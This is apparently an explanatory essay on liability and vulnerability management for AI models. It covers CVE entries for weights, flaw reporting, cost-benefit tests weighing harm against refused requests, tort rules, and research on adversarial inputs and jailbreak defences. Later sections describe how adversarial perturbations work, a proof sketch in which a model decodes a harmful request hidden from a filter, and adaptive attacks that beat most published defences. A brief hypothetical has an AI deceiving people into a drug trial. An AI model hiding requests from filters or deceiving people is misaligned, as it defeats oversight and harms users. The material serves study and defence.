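A model file is a more natural candidate for a CVE entry. It has a version, it can stay in circulation for years, and a particular person or company usually released it. Their imaginary entry, CVE-tee, described a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two popular object detectors. An entry this specific would allow more precise advice. A site that uses the detectors for security could require a uniform or switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools a thermal camera is harder to make than a printed T-shirt.

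But every trained model in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have carried an open CVE. Spring and colleagues thought this might be a useful warning but might also discourage researchers from sharing models, and they again made no recommendation. They thought the CVE rules wouldn't need to change, but the entries would stay open for an unknown length of time because nobody knew how to close them.

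CVE-2019-8760 may be a real case. It concerns a flaw in Face ID, the Apple software that unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face. Apple said that it fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models", which most naturally means that it replaced one set of weights with another that unlocked the phone for the wrong person less often. Apple gave no details, so we cannot tell how much rarer these failures became, or whether Apple could have trained the better model in the first place.

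For both gradient descent and the T-shirt, Spring and colleagues looked for a fix that would close the entry. That is the right approach for telling customers whether they are safe. But a vulnerability can be avoidable even without such a fix, because a developer who has no secure method may still have a safer one, and may have been careless not to use it.

### From CERT to CISA

In August 2023, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by Lai and CISA adviser Jonathan Spring, applied the agency's main principle, "secure by design", to AI. Under this principle, a manufacturer treats its customers' security as a core requirement throughout a product's life, instead of leaving them to add protection afterwards. Lai and Spring wanted AI engineers to adopt CVE numbers and to include models and their data in software bills of materials, which are inventories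 of a product's components. They wanted this for "every model, every system, every time". Two months later, CISA and 13 other governments stated that the principles also apply to makers of AI models, according to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023).

This puts responsibility on the developer, but it is weaker support for avoidable flaws in weights than it may appear. When CISA condemns SQL injection, it can point to parameterised queries as the fix, but Lai and Spring name no training method that prevents attacks using adversarial inputs. They treat these attacks as a problem that remains after a developer adopts all the ordinary security practices. They also think the problem matters mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the server can change the model's outputs without adversarial inputs.

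### What the register contains

The number of AI entries in the CVE register has grown since then, though few concern weights. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a team of AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI. Two thirds of those (1.05% of the total) were conventional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and the rest (0.52%, or roughly 670 entries) involved attacks on AI itself. Even that smaller group presumably includes flaws in applications, such as the prompt injection in GitLab.

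Spring and colleagues predicted that giving model files CVE numbers would add at most several hundred entries a year. The CVE list took in 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), so the added volume is a weak reason to exclude weights.

The low count reflects decisions about what to register as much as where the flaws are. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products, but its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally excludes problems on the company's servers, where its best-known models run. When the CVE Program's AI working group surveyed its members about which AI cases should get a number, the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Board's minutes for January 2025.

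*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, a 2024 paper, proposes a separate global database because systems such as CVE were built for flaws in code and do not account for vulnerabilities that emerge from a model's behaviour or the quality of its training data. That is a fair description of how these systems are used, but Spring and colleagues showed that the rules leave more room for such vulnerabilities. The same applies to weakness types. In a note on *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category added to its catalogue in April 2026, MITRE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. MITRE also concedes that people still find it hard to tell an attack on AI from the underlying weakness. For example, a jailbreak prompt is an attack, and writing down the prompt is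 much easier than saying what in the model makes it work.

### When does a mistake become a flaw?

One wrong answer seldom shows that a model is flawed. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may require only the next scheduled retraining. But a simple method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. They also describe "not-even-once" incidents, which the developer finds so unacceptable that a single case counts.

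Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Developers would publish the intent and scope, and an independent panel would settle disputes, because either side can misuse statistics. Someone can collect a damning set of errors from a model that is performing normally, and a vendor can dismiss a valid report by saying that the system is operating within its parameters, which no outsider can check. A developer could also escape criticism by stating a very narrow scope, so the scope would be extended to common uses that the developer hadn't foreseen.

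This procedure shows that a behaviour is a flaw, but not that anyone could have prevented it. Developers might have had no way to prevent a not-even-once incident, yet could easily have avoided a routine error.

Evidence about prevention depends partly on what developers tell one another. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They describe AI flaw reporting as "decades behind" its software equivalent. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the reporting channels existed. Most forms identify the model only by name, although developers also need to know the version, the mode and whether the person used a website or another company's product. There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

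FLARE-AI, the system they built, accepts reports of any kind of flaw. Users first state whether harm has already happened and whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose. They can then send a single report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. (Reports of child sexual abuse material follow a separate route, since possessing the evidence can be a crime.) Wider sharing would help establish what each developer knew and when, which Christey's first two criteria for an unforgivable flaw depend on. To work out how often a model fails, someone would also need to know how many requests it handled without failing.

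### Comparing two sets of weights

The main argument that weights can have avoidable flaws is that developers choose the process that produces the weights, even though they don't write the weights themselves. If another feasible process would have produced weights that failed less often, and the improvement outweighed the downsides of using that process, the extra failures were avoidable.

An alternative training process was feasible only if the method was known at the time and the developer could have obtained the data and computing power and had some reason to expect an improvement before seeing the result. Otherwise, every failure would look avoidable in hindsight as soon as somebody invented a way to prevent it. Two training runs that follow the same recipe from different random starting points can also produce models with somewhat different failure rates, so a fair comparison uses each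 process's average results rather than single runs.

The cost has to include any usefulness that the model loses. A model that refuses every request never helps an attacker, but it never helps anyone else either. The basic formula weighs a measure's cost C only against the harm it prevents, n × (p − q) × h. If the measure also makes the model wrongly refuse a share b of the n requests, each worth v to the user, the prevented failures were avoidable only if

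C + n × b × v < n × (p − q) × h

Suppose a model handles 100 million requests and fails seriously on 100 of them. An extra round of training would have cost $1.5 million and cut the failures to 20. If each failure does $50,000 of harm on average, preventing 80 of them saves $4 million. The developer should have paid for the training, so those 80 failures were avoidable and the other 20 are residual risk. But if the training also makes the model refuse 0.1% of useful requests, worth $30 each, and nearly all requests are useful, about 100,000 refusals add a loss of $3 million. The total cost is then $4.5 million, which is more than the training saves.

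| | No useful requests refused | 0.1% of useful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Cost of the training | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Value of refused requests | $0 | $3.0 million |
| Total cost | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Were the 80 failures avoidable by this measure? | Yes | No |

The second verdict applies only to this version of the measure. A milder version might prevent 60 failures and refuse only 0.02% of useful requests. It would save $3 million and cost $2.1 million ($1.5 million for training, as before, and $600,000 for the refusals), so those 60 failures would have been avoidable. A developer who tried and rejected one overly strict version therefore hasn't shown that the failures were unavoidable.

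The figure of 80 is also a net one. New weights can fail where the old ones succeeded, so the retrained model's 20 failures may include some that weren't among the original 100. Perhaps it would have spared 85 of the people harmed and harmed 5 others. The developer should still have chosen the retrained model, but nobody can list the 80 people it would have saved.

The answer also depends on what surrounds the weights, so NVIDIA is partly right. Suppose the application has a filter that catches 90 of the 100 failures before they cause harm. The extra training would then prevent only about 8 of the remaining 10, saving $400,000, and would no longer be worth $1.5 million even if it didn't make the model any less useful. The same weights could therefore have an avoidable vulnerability when people download and run them without a filter, but not when the developer serves them behind one. A developer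 who plans to offer the weights both ways has to count both groups of users when deciding whether the training is worthwhile.

### Who sets the values, and how well anyone knows the rates

The result in this example depends largely on the chosen estimates, because small changes to them can reverse it. With 0.1% of useful requests refused, the measure becomes worthwhile if the average harm is more than $56,250 instead of $50,000, or if a refused request is worth less than $25 instead of $30.

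A developer left to itself will probably set the values by their effect on its own business. It notices refusals quickly because annoyed customers complain or leave, whereas the harm may fall on strangers who have never used the product. A calculation meant to judge the developer's conduct should count harm to everyone. It should also count only the value the user actually loses from a refusal, which may be less than the full value of the answer if the user can rephrase the request or go to another model. An average of $50,000 can also leave out rare failures that do far more harm. If one failure in a thousand causes $100 million of damage, that alone adds $100,000 to the average and makes the measure worth its cost even with the refusals.

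Some of these judgements are normative rather than technical. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour, and that others may dispute theirs. Putting a price on a leaked medical record involves a similar judgement. Spring and colleagues' idea of treating acceptable error rates as the security policy also requires someone to decide what is acceptable, and by default that is the developer.

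The failure rates are also uncertain, especially when failures are rare. Suppose testers send the original model 3 million typical requests and see three failures. Their best estimate is one in a million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per million. Over 100 million requests, that means 21 to 292 failures. A measure that prevents four fifths of them would save between $0.8 million and $11.7 million, so it might or might not justify a cost of $1.5 million, let alone $4.5 million. Testing the improved model would not help much, because if its true rate is 0.2 per million, 3 million requests will more often than not produce no failures.

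These figures hold only if the test requests resemble real ones, and attackers deliberately send requests that don't. If 1,000 of the 100 million requests come from people using a jailbreak that works 10% of the time, they add 100 failures and double the total. Training that prevents four fifths of ordinary failures might lower the jailbreak's success rate only from 10% to 9%, which would prevent 10 of those 100. A developer therefore needs separate estimates for ordinary users and for attackers, and the estimate for attackers can go out of date as soon as somebody publishes a better jailbreak.

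## The case for liability whether or not the flaw was avoidable

If even the developer can only roughly estimate a model's failure rates, a third party injured by the model has little hope of proving them in court. That person would also have to show what another training run would have achieved and cost. One response is to make the developer pay for the harm its model causes, whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

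### Leaving the calculation to the developer

The problem of proof is older than AI. The American judge Roger Traynor, quoted in Lawfare, observed that mass production had left the public unable to see or understand how manufacturers made things, often because the processes were trade secrets. Strict products liability grew out of that concern. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), many AI labs similarly disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to establish liability after harm occurs.

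Even with the records, a court would have to decide whether, for example, a different mix of training data would have made a failure rarer, and the developer's own engineers may disagree about that. If developers learn that courts count safety tests but can't judge how well developers clean their data, they also have reason to run more tests and neglect the data. A developer that pays for the harm whether or not the flaw was avoidable gains from both testing the model and cleaning the data well.

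Ramakrishnan thinks people exaggerate this difficulty. Courts already judge car makers by their policies, their release decisions and the fatality rates of their vehicles, and they judge human error without understanding the brain. The comparison seems right for a developer that skipped its tests or ignored a known danger, but it helps less when the claim is that different training data would have cut failures by a third.

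Strict liability leaves the developer to weigh costs against harm. In the earlier example, £5,000 of data filtering would have cut failures from 0.2% to 0.05% of a million uses, with £10 of harm per failure. A developer liable for every failure would pay £20,000 without the filtering and £10,000 with it, half for the filtering and half for the 500 failures that remain. The developer will therefore buy the filtering without a court having to work out these figures.

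Now suppose the developer's engineers think of a further measure, unknown outside the company, that costs £2,000 and cuts failures to 0.01%. It would prevent another £4,000 of harm, so a developer liable for all harm from failures would adopt it, but one liable only for negligence might not, because no victim could tell a court what the company had failed to do.

The developer would still pay £1,000 for the last 100 failures, which were nobody's fault. Economists see an advantage in this too, because the price of the product rises to cover the harm it does, so people use less of it. If the harm exceeds what customers will pay, the developer has reason not to release the product.

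### Weil's proposal

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that the law treat developing the most capable AI systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. American law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, and people who undertake them must pay for foreseeable harm from the inherent danger even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil thinks this suits AI because nobody yet knows which precautions are enough. A developer could adopt every accepted safeguard and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. If following best practice protected the developer from liability, it would have little reason to wait for better practices.

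Weil also thinks negligence cases overlook the decision to undertake the activity at all. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In a July 2026 manuscript, he applies this to model behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. A court would find nothing to fault because no precaution was available.

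Ramakrishnan, who quotes the manuscript, replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, in which Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. This suggests that developers don't expect the defence to work.

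The definition of an avoidable vulnerability can include his point, since the developer can also choose to hold a model back. Doing so gives up all the good the model would have done, so this option makes failures avoidable only when the model does more harm than good. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree mostly about whether courts would consider that comparison.

Negligence law can also leave victims uncompensated when a precaution would have prevented fewer than half of the failures. The data filtering would have prevented three quarters of them, so each victim can say that it would probably have prevented their injury. If it would have prevented only 40%, no victim could say so, and under the usual "more likely than not" standard of proof, a careless developer might pay none of them. Under strict liability, victims need only show that the model caused their injury. Ramakrishnan replies that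 courts often relax the standard. In one American case, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury could find that the negligence caused it.

### Harm too large to pay for

Neither rule has much effect on a company once the possible damages exceed everything it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below give each programme's cost plus the damages the developer can expect to pay, assuming a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

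| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's total, strict liability | Developer's total, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,000m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,000m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m | $200m |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. Under strict liability, the developer does best by choosing the basic one. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced one, because that frees it from liability. Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for negligence, but the advantage depends on the standard the court sets. If the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would again choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy, because that would cost it $60 million rather than $200 million.

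Weil's remedy, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Whoever was responsible would pay for those injuries and also for the risk that such a system might have done something far worse. Whether this works depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm and no developer can pay more than $10 billion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, an extra $5 billion in damages for each would cover the harm. If there were only 10, each would require an extra $500 billion, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, developers may need official approval before release, and also discusses compulsory liability insurance.

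### The perfection tax

Strict liability for defective products raises a different difficulty, because it depends on what counts as a defect. Geistfeld's "perfection tax" arises because the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law, defines malfunctions by what the maker intended. He traces this to most lawyers' assumption that the drafters of section 402A of the Second Restatement, which set out strict liability for products, had manufacturing defects in mind. Nearly all malfunctions of physical products come from manufacturing defects, so the Third Restatement defined malfunctions and manufacturing defects in the same way.

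This causes little trouble with an airbag, which its maker intends to inflate on particular physical triggers, such as a sharp enough deceleration. A passenger hurt in a crash too gentle to set it off can still argue that the maker chose the wrong trigger, but would have to prove a design defect.

For comparison, a developer might build a filter to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make poisons. Dangerous requests can be worded in endless ways, so the developer can't list every wording that should trigger the filter. It intends instead that no such explanation gets through. If the filter fails once in a million uses, that failure is a malfunction, and the developer is liable however carefully it built the filter.

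A developer with a filter can owe more than one without. Suppose that 100 million uses would cause 10,000 injuries without a filter and 100 with one, and that damages are $50,000 per injury. The developer with the filter owes $5 million. The developer without one never intended to block anything, so its victims must prove a design defect. If fewer than 1% of them succeed, it owes less than the developer whose filter prevented 9,900 injuries.

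This is unlikely for an ordinary filter, because victims could point to all the competitors that use one. The tax would fall most heavily on safety measures that nobody else has tried, since a court would be unlikely to call their absence a defect. Supporters of strict liability most want developers to look for these measures. A developer might try to avoid the tax by announcing a modest aim, such as blocking 99% of dangerous requests, but then it would be setting its own legal standard.

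### What consumers expect

Geistfeld would return to section 402A, which he thinks lawyers have misread. He builds on work by Michael Green to argue that the section rests on a kind of warranty, under which a product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations, whatever its maker intended. This warranty comes from tort law, so it protects people who have no contract with the maker, and the maker can't disclaim it. A Jotwell review of his earlier work quotes the section's wording, "a condition not contemplated by the ultimate consumer".

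A court would then compare the filter's performance with what consumers would expect after an adequate warning. It would not need to know what a different training run would have achieved. If the developer accurately warned that the filter fails about once in a million uses, a single failure is not a malfunction, but the developer could be liable if the filter fails fifty times as often.

This test and the test of avoidability can give opposite results. A developer that warns of a high failure rate may escape liability even though it could have cut that rate cheaply. A developer may also have to pay for a failure that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, because it gave no warning.

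The first of these results suggests that warnings could excuse too much. Geistfeld would presumably answer that an adequate warning lowers expectations only about inherent dangers, and that a danger the developer could have removed in an afternoon is not inherent. That limit is sensible, but applying it brings back the question of whether the developer could have avoided the danger.

People may also have no settled expectations of a chatbot. Some trust it too much and others too little, and advertising can push them either way. If people expected chatbots to be unreliable, developers would face a low standard. Published failure rates would help people form realistic expectations. Some failures can be judged without statistics, such as Ramakrishnan's examples of a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide or confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting against him.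 The test gives the least guidance in cases like a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis.

Cases involving bystanders are harder still. The victim of a cyberattack that used a chatbot's code never read the warning to users and had no expectations about the filter. If that warning counts against the victim, developers can limit their liability to strangers by warning their customers. If it doesn't, developers may need a nearly perfect filter to avoid liability to strangers. For economic and emotional injuries, Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could base a duty of care on the clear safety expectations of third parties as well as consumers. That duty would protect bystanders only when the developer was careless.

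### What strict liability might deter

Suppose someone asks a free chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. The answer is worth $1 to the user and earns the developer 1 cent. A few people use such answers to hurt themselves, causing harm that averages 5 cents per answer. Answering does far more good than harm, but a developer that pays for all the harm loses 4 cents per answer and will train the model to refuse. Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

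Weil replies that customers will pay higher prices for AI whose benefits exceed its risks, so liability would slow development only where the risks rival the benefits. This argument works for benefits that a developer can charge for. Weil would subsidise the other benefits, but Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could take a general subsidy and still refuse to answer the question about doses.

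Strict liability could either discourage or encourage open releases. Developers might find publication too expensive if they had to pay for everything that strangers do with the weights. But the victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove that the attacker used those weights, whereas a developer that runs the model itself can keep records. Strict liability could therefore make it cheaper to publish a dangerous model than to host it. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a court might find the publication careless.

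Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem with testing. Evidence that a model can cause harm helps victims prove causation, so a strictly liable developer has some reason not to look for it. Developers have the same reason under negligence, but there a record of careful testing also helps their defence. This weakens the claim that strict liability rewards the search for new precautions.

Under strict liability, the public could also pay twice to insure the same injuries. Geistfeld notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance. If the developer's insurance covers their injuries too, the public pays for it through higher prices. People could then be worse off even if strict liability made AI safer.

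Some lawyers would therefore use strict liability selectively or hardly at all. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) objects to applying the same rule to an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot, and *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) would vary the rule with the application and the type of harm. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as an AI encouraging suicide. Victims could then get their case to a jury without the training records, and developers could still show that they had taken care. This deals with much of the problem of proof, but it does little for someone harmed by the plausible misdiagnosis, because the training records might be the only evidence that the error was avoidable.

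A more basic criticism is that lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI under any of these rules. They leave highly technical decisions to whichever judges and juries hear the cases, and give a few plaintiffs large sums while others get nothing. Managers also tend to disregard catastrophes too large to price, so liability may do least to prevent the greatest dangers. Critics who take this view would let developers and their customers divide foreseeable risks by contract, or would limit liability for developers that accept a regulator or meet agreed standards. Contracts suit a business that buys a chatbot to serve its customers, but they don't help a stranger whom the chatbot injures, who never signed one and who bears the loss if the developer does not.

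## Adversarial inputs: how much of the weakness can be removed

Under any liability rule, a developer deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know how much that spending would reduce a weakness. Researchers have studied this longest for adversarial inputs, starting with image classifiers several years before chatbots.

### Small changes that add up

An image classifier turns the colour values of a picture into a label, such as "cat". Around 2013, researchers discovered that they could alter a picture too slightly for anyone to notice and still make a classifier confidently mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in 2014. Imagine a simple classifier that multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero:

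score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A 224 by 224 pixel picture has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can lower the score by reducing each value with a positive weight by 0.004 and raising each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00004, but together they lower it by about 6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by less than 0.02.

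Real classifiers are far more complicated than a sum, but over such small changes they behave enough like one for the attack to work. The attacker finds which way to change each colour value using the same calculus as training, but keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the error responds to each colour value.

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. Let L be the model's error on a picture x with correct label y, let δ be the change to the picture, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any one value. The aim is then:

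minimum over weights w of the average over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

For each picture, the training program searches for the change that most increases the error under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. The new weights have different weak points, so the next step needs a new search. If each search takes ten slope calculations, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

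A developer can't save that money by preparing the attacked pictures in advance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training on a fixed set of attacks quickly fails once the attacker looks for new ones. Even the full method, which searches for new attacks during training, helps only against the kinds of change that the search covers.

### Fragile patterns and the price of ignoring them

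In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that training produces such weights because the patterns an attacker exploits also help to classify ordinary pictures. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and altered each picture slightly so that a trained classifier would assign it to another class, chosen at random. They then labelled the picture with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63% of unaltered test pictures right, when guessing would get 10%. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will use those patterns even though they are fragile.

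Training a model not to rely on fragile clues can lower its accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an invented example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Suppose one strong clue points to the right label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 faint clues, each almost pure noise, with an average of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. The average of all the faint clues has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points the right way more than 99% of the time. But an attacker can reverse that average by shifting each faint clue by 0.06, a change that barely affects the strong clue, whose value is 1 or −1.

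The developer has to choose between a classifier that is right 95% of the time, even under attack, and one that is right 99% of the time when it is not under attack. No classifier can achieve both. If the strong clue is right with probability p and a classifier errs on a share d of ordinary cases, its accuracy under attack is at most d × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and d = 0.01, its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

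Real pictures may differ from this example. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that pictures of different classes in common collections lie further apart than the attacks can move them, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. If so, developers lose accuracy because of their training methods and the amount of data they have, both of which can improve.

Defences against adversarial inputs have improved a good deal. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier gets almost every picture wrong when an attacker can change colour values by up to 8 steps on a 256-step scale. A classifier trained with the adversarial training that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017 got about 46% of attacked pictures and 87% of ordinary pictures right. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% against a stronger set of attacks, and 94% on ordinary pictures. They predicted that the method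 would level off at about 90% with more computing. They estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some attacks change a small picture so much that its old label no longer fits.

Adversarial training removes many of the failures caused by this narrow kind of attack, but it makes the model slightly less accurate and much more expensive. If a developer skips it, whether those failures were avoidable depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the classifier and how much harm a mistake would do.

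### From pictures to text

The formula is workable for images because it limits which changes an attacker may make: each value can move by at most ε. Language models have no such limit, since an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. The inner maximum then runs over every possible text, far more than any search can cover.

A developer can get a guarantee by restoring the limit on how much a few words can affect the result. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model judge many copies of a prompt, each with a different random selection of words hidden, and take a majority vote. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, each copy shows 20, and an attacker changes two. About 64% of the copies show neither changed word, so the attacker can influence at most 36% of the votes. A verdict with more than 86% of the votes will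 therefore keep its majority after any two-word change.

In tests on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The inequality Cheng and colleagues published uses a smaller margin than this reasoning requires, so their certificates probably overstate the guarantee, but the measured drop doesn't depend on the inequality. The guarantee covers only changes to a few words, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who rephrases the whole request.

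### What the impossibility proofs rule out

If no guarantee could cover all prompts, that would seem to support NVIDIA's view that models are inherently susceptible to adversarial inputs. Two recent proofs are relevant, but both are narrower than they may sound.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Each prompt x has a score f(x) for how badly the model responds to it, and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. An ideal wrapper D would be continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites. It would leave safe prompts unchanged. It would also be complete, meaning that every rewritten prompt is safe.

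No wrapper can have all three if the score also varies continuously, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, which means that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. The proof takes four steps:

1. Consider the prompts that D leaves unchanged. Because D is continuous, any prompt that unchanged prompts approach ever more closely is itself unchanged.
2. Every safe prompt is unchanged, so any prompt that safe prompts approach in this way is unchanged too.
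3. Because the space is connected, the safe region must have an edge. At least one prompt z lies on that edge without being safe, and its score is exactly τ.
4. By step 2, D leaves z unchanged. The model therefore receives a prompt that isn't safe, and D is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, but that doesn't establish how much the theorem matters in practice. In a simple example, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score equals its position, and the threshold is 0.5. A wrapper could leave prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and reflect the rest about 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1 and 0.6 becomes 0.4. This wrapper is continuous and preserves every safe prompt. Its only failure is the borderline prompt at 0.5, so a developer would be very happy with it. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour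 at the threshold is benign.

A stronger theorem guarantees that some clearly unsafe prompts stay unsafe, but only if the score rises steeply enough beyond the edge. The slope must exceed ℓ × (K + 1), where K is the largest factor by which the wrapper stretches the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes in the direction the wrapper moves a prompt. On the line, the slope, K and ℓ are all 1, so the theorem doesn't apply because the slope would have to exceed 2.

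The trilemma also leaves out most of what developers actually do. It does not cover:

- training the model to behave differently, or changing its architecture
- hard blocklists and classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer, which are not continuous
- filters on the model's output
- systems that refuse or redirect a prompt, combine several defences, adjust their threshold or call in a human reviewer

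Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for a finite list of prompts, because text comes in separate words and continuity may not matter for it. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every unsafe one safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. That is hardly an objection to a wrapper, which is meant to replace attacks with harmless prompts. But a company should log prompts before rewriting them, since afterwards it can't tell an attack from the harmless prompt that replaced it.

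Their experiment shows how much the continuity condition matters. They mapped the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on a grid that varied how indirect a request was and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. A discontinuous wrapper, which could move a request by up to eight cells, left none of them unsafe. For the newer GPT-5 mini, no cell was unsafe by the same threshold, so the trilemma did not apply. Whether it applies to a model therefore depends partly on the model's weights.

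The other proof, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), concerns filters that block prompts, which the trilemma leaves out. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. A toy puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. A solver has to do the squarings in order, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. Whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and that the remainders of powers of 2 therefore repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Ten squarings give 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody else can find this shortcut.

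In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. The result looks like random bits. A program that writes text uses random bits to choose between words, so the attacker gives it these bits instead, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

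Ball and colleagues also prove that models can exist whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They assume that harm is hard to recognise from the text, as it might be in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. But their proof shows only that there exists a model that defeats its filter, and that model has a built-in decoder for secret messages. They admit that its behaviour is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later turned into real attacks. The result should worry a company that filters a model it doesn't trust, but it is less relevant to a developer that trained its own model and had no reason to build in a decoder.

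Neither proof gives a failure rate. Even if both are correct, a developer could still cut successful attacks by a factor of a thousand, and that reduction is what matters for avoidability.

### What happened when the attackers adapted

The experimental evidence is more troubling than the proofs. Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

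Nasr and colleagues instead ran a loop that proposed attacks, scored the results, kept the most promising and used them to improve the next batch. They chose the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The rates below are the shares of test cases in which an attack eventually succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Name | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
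| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
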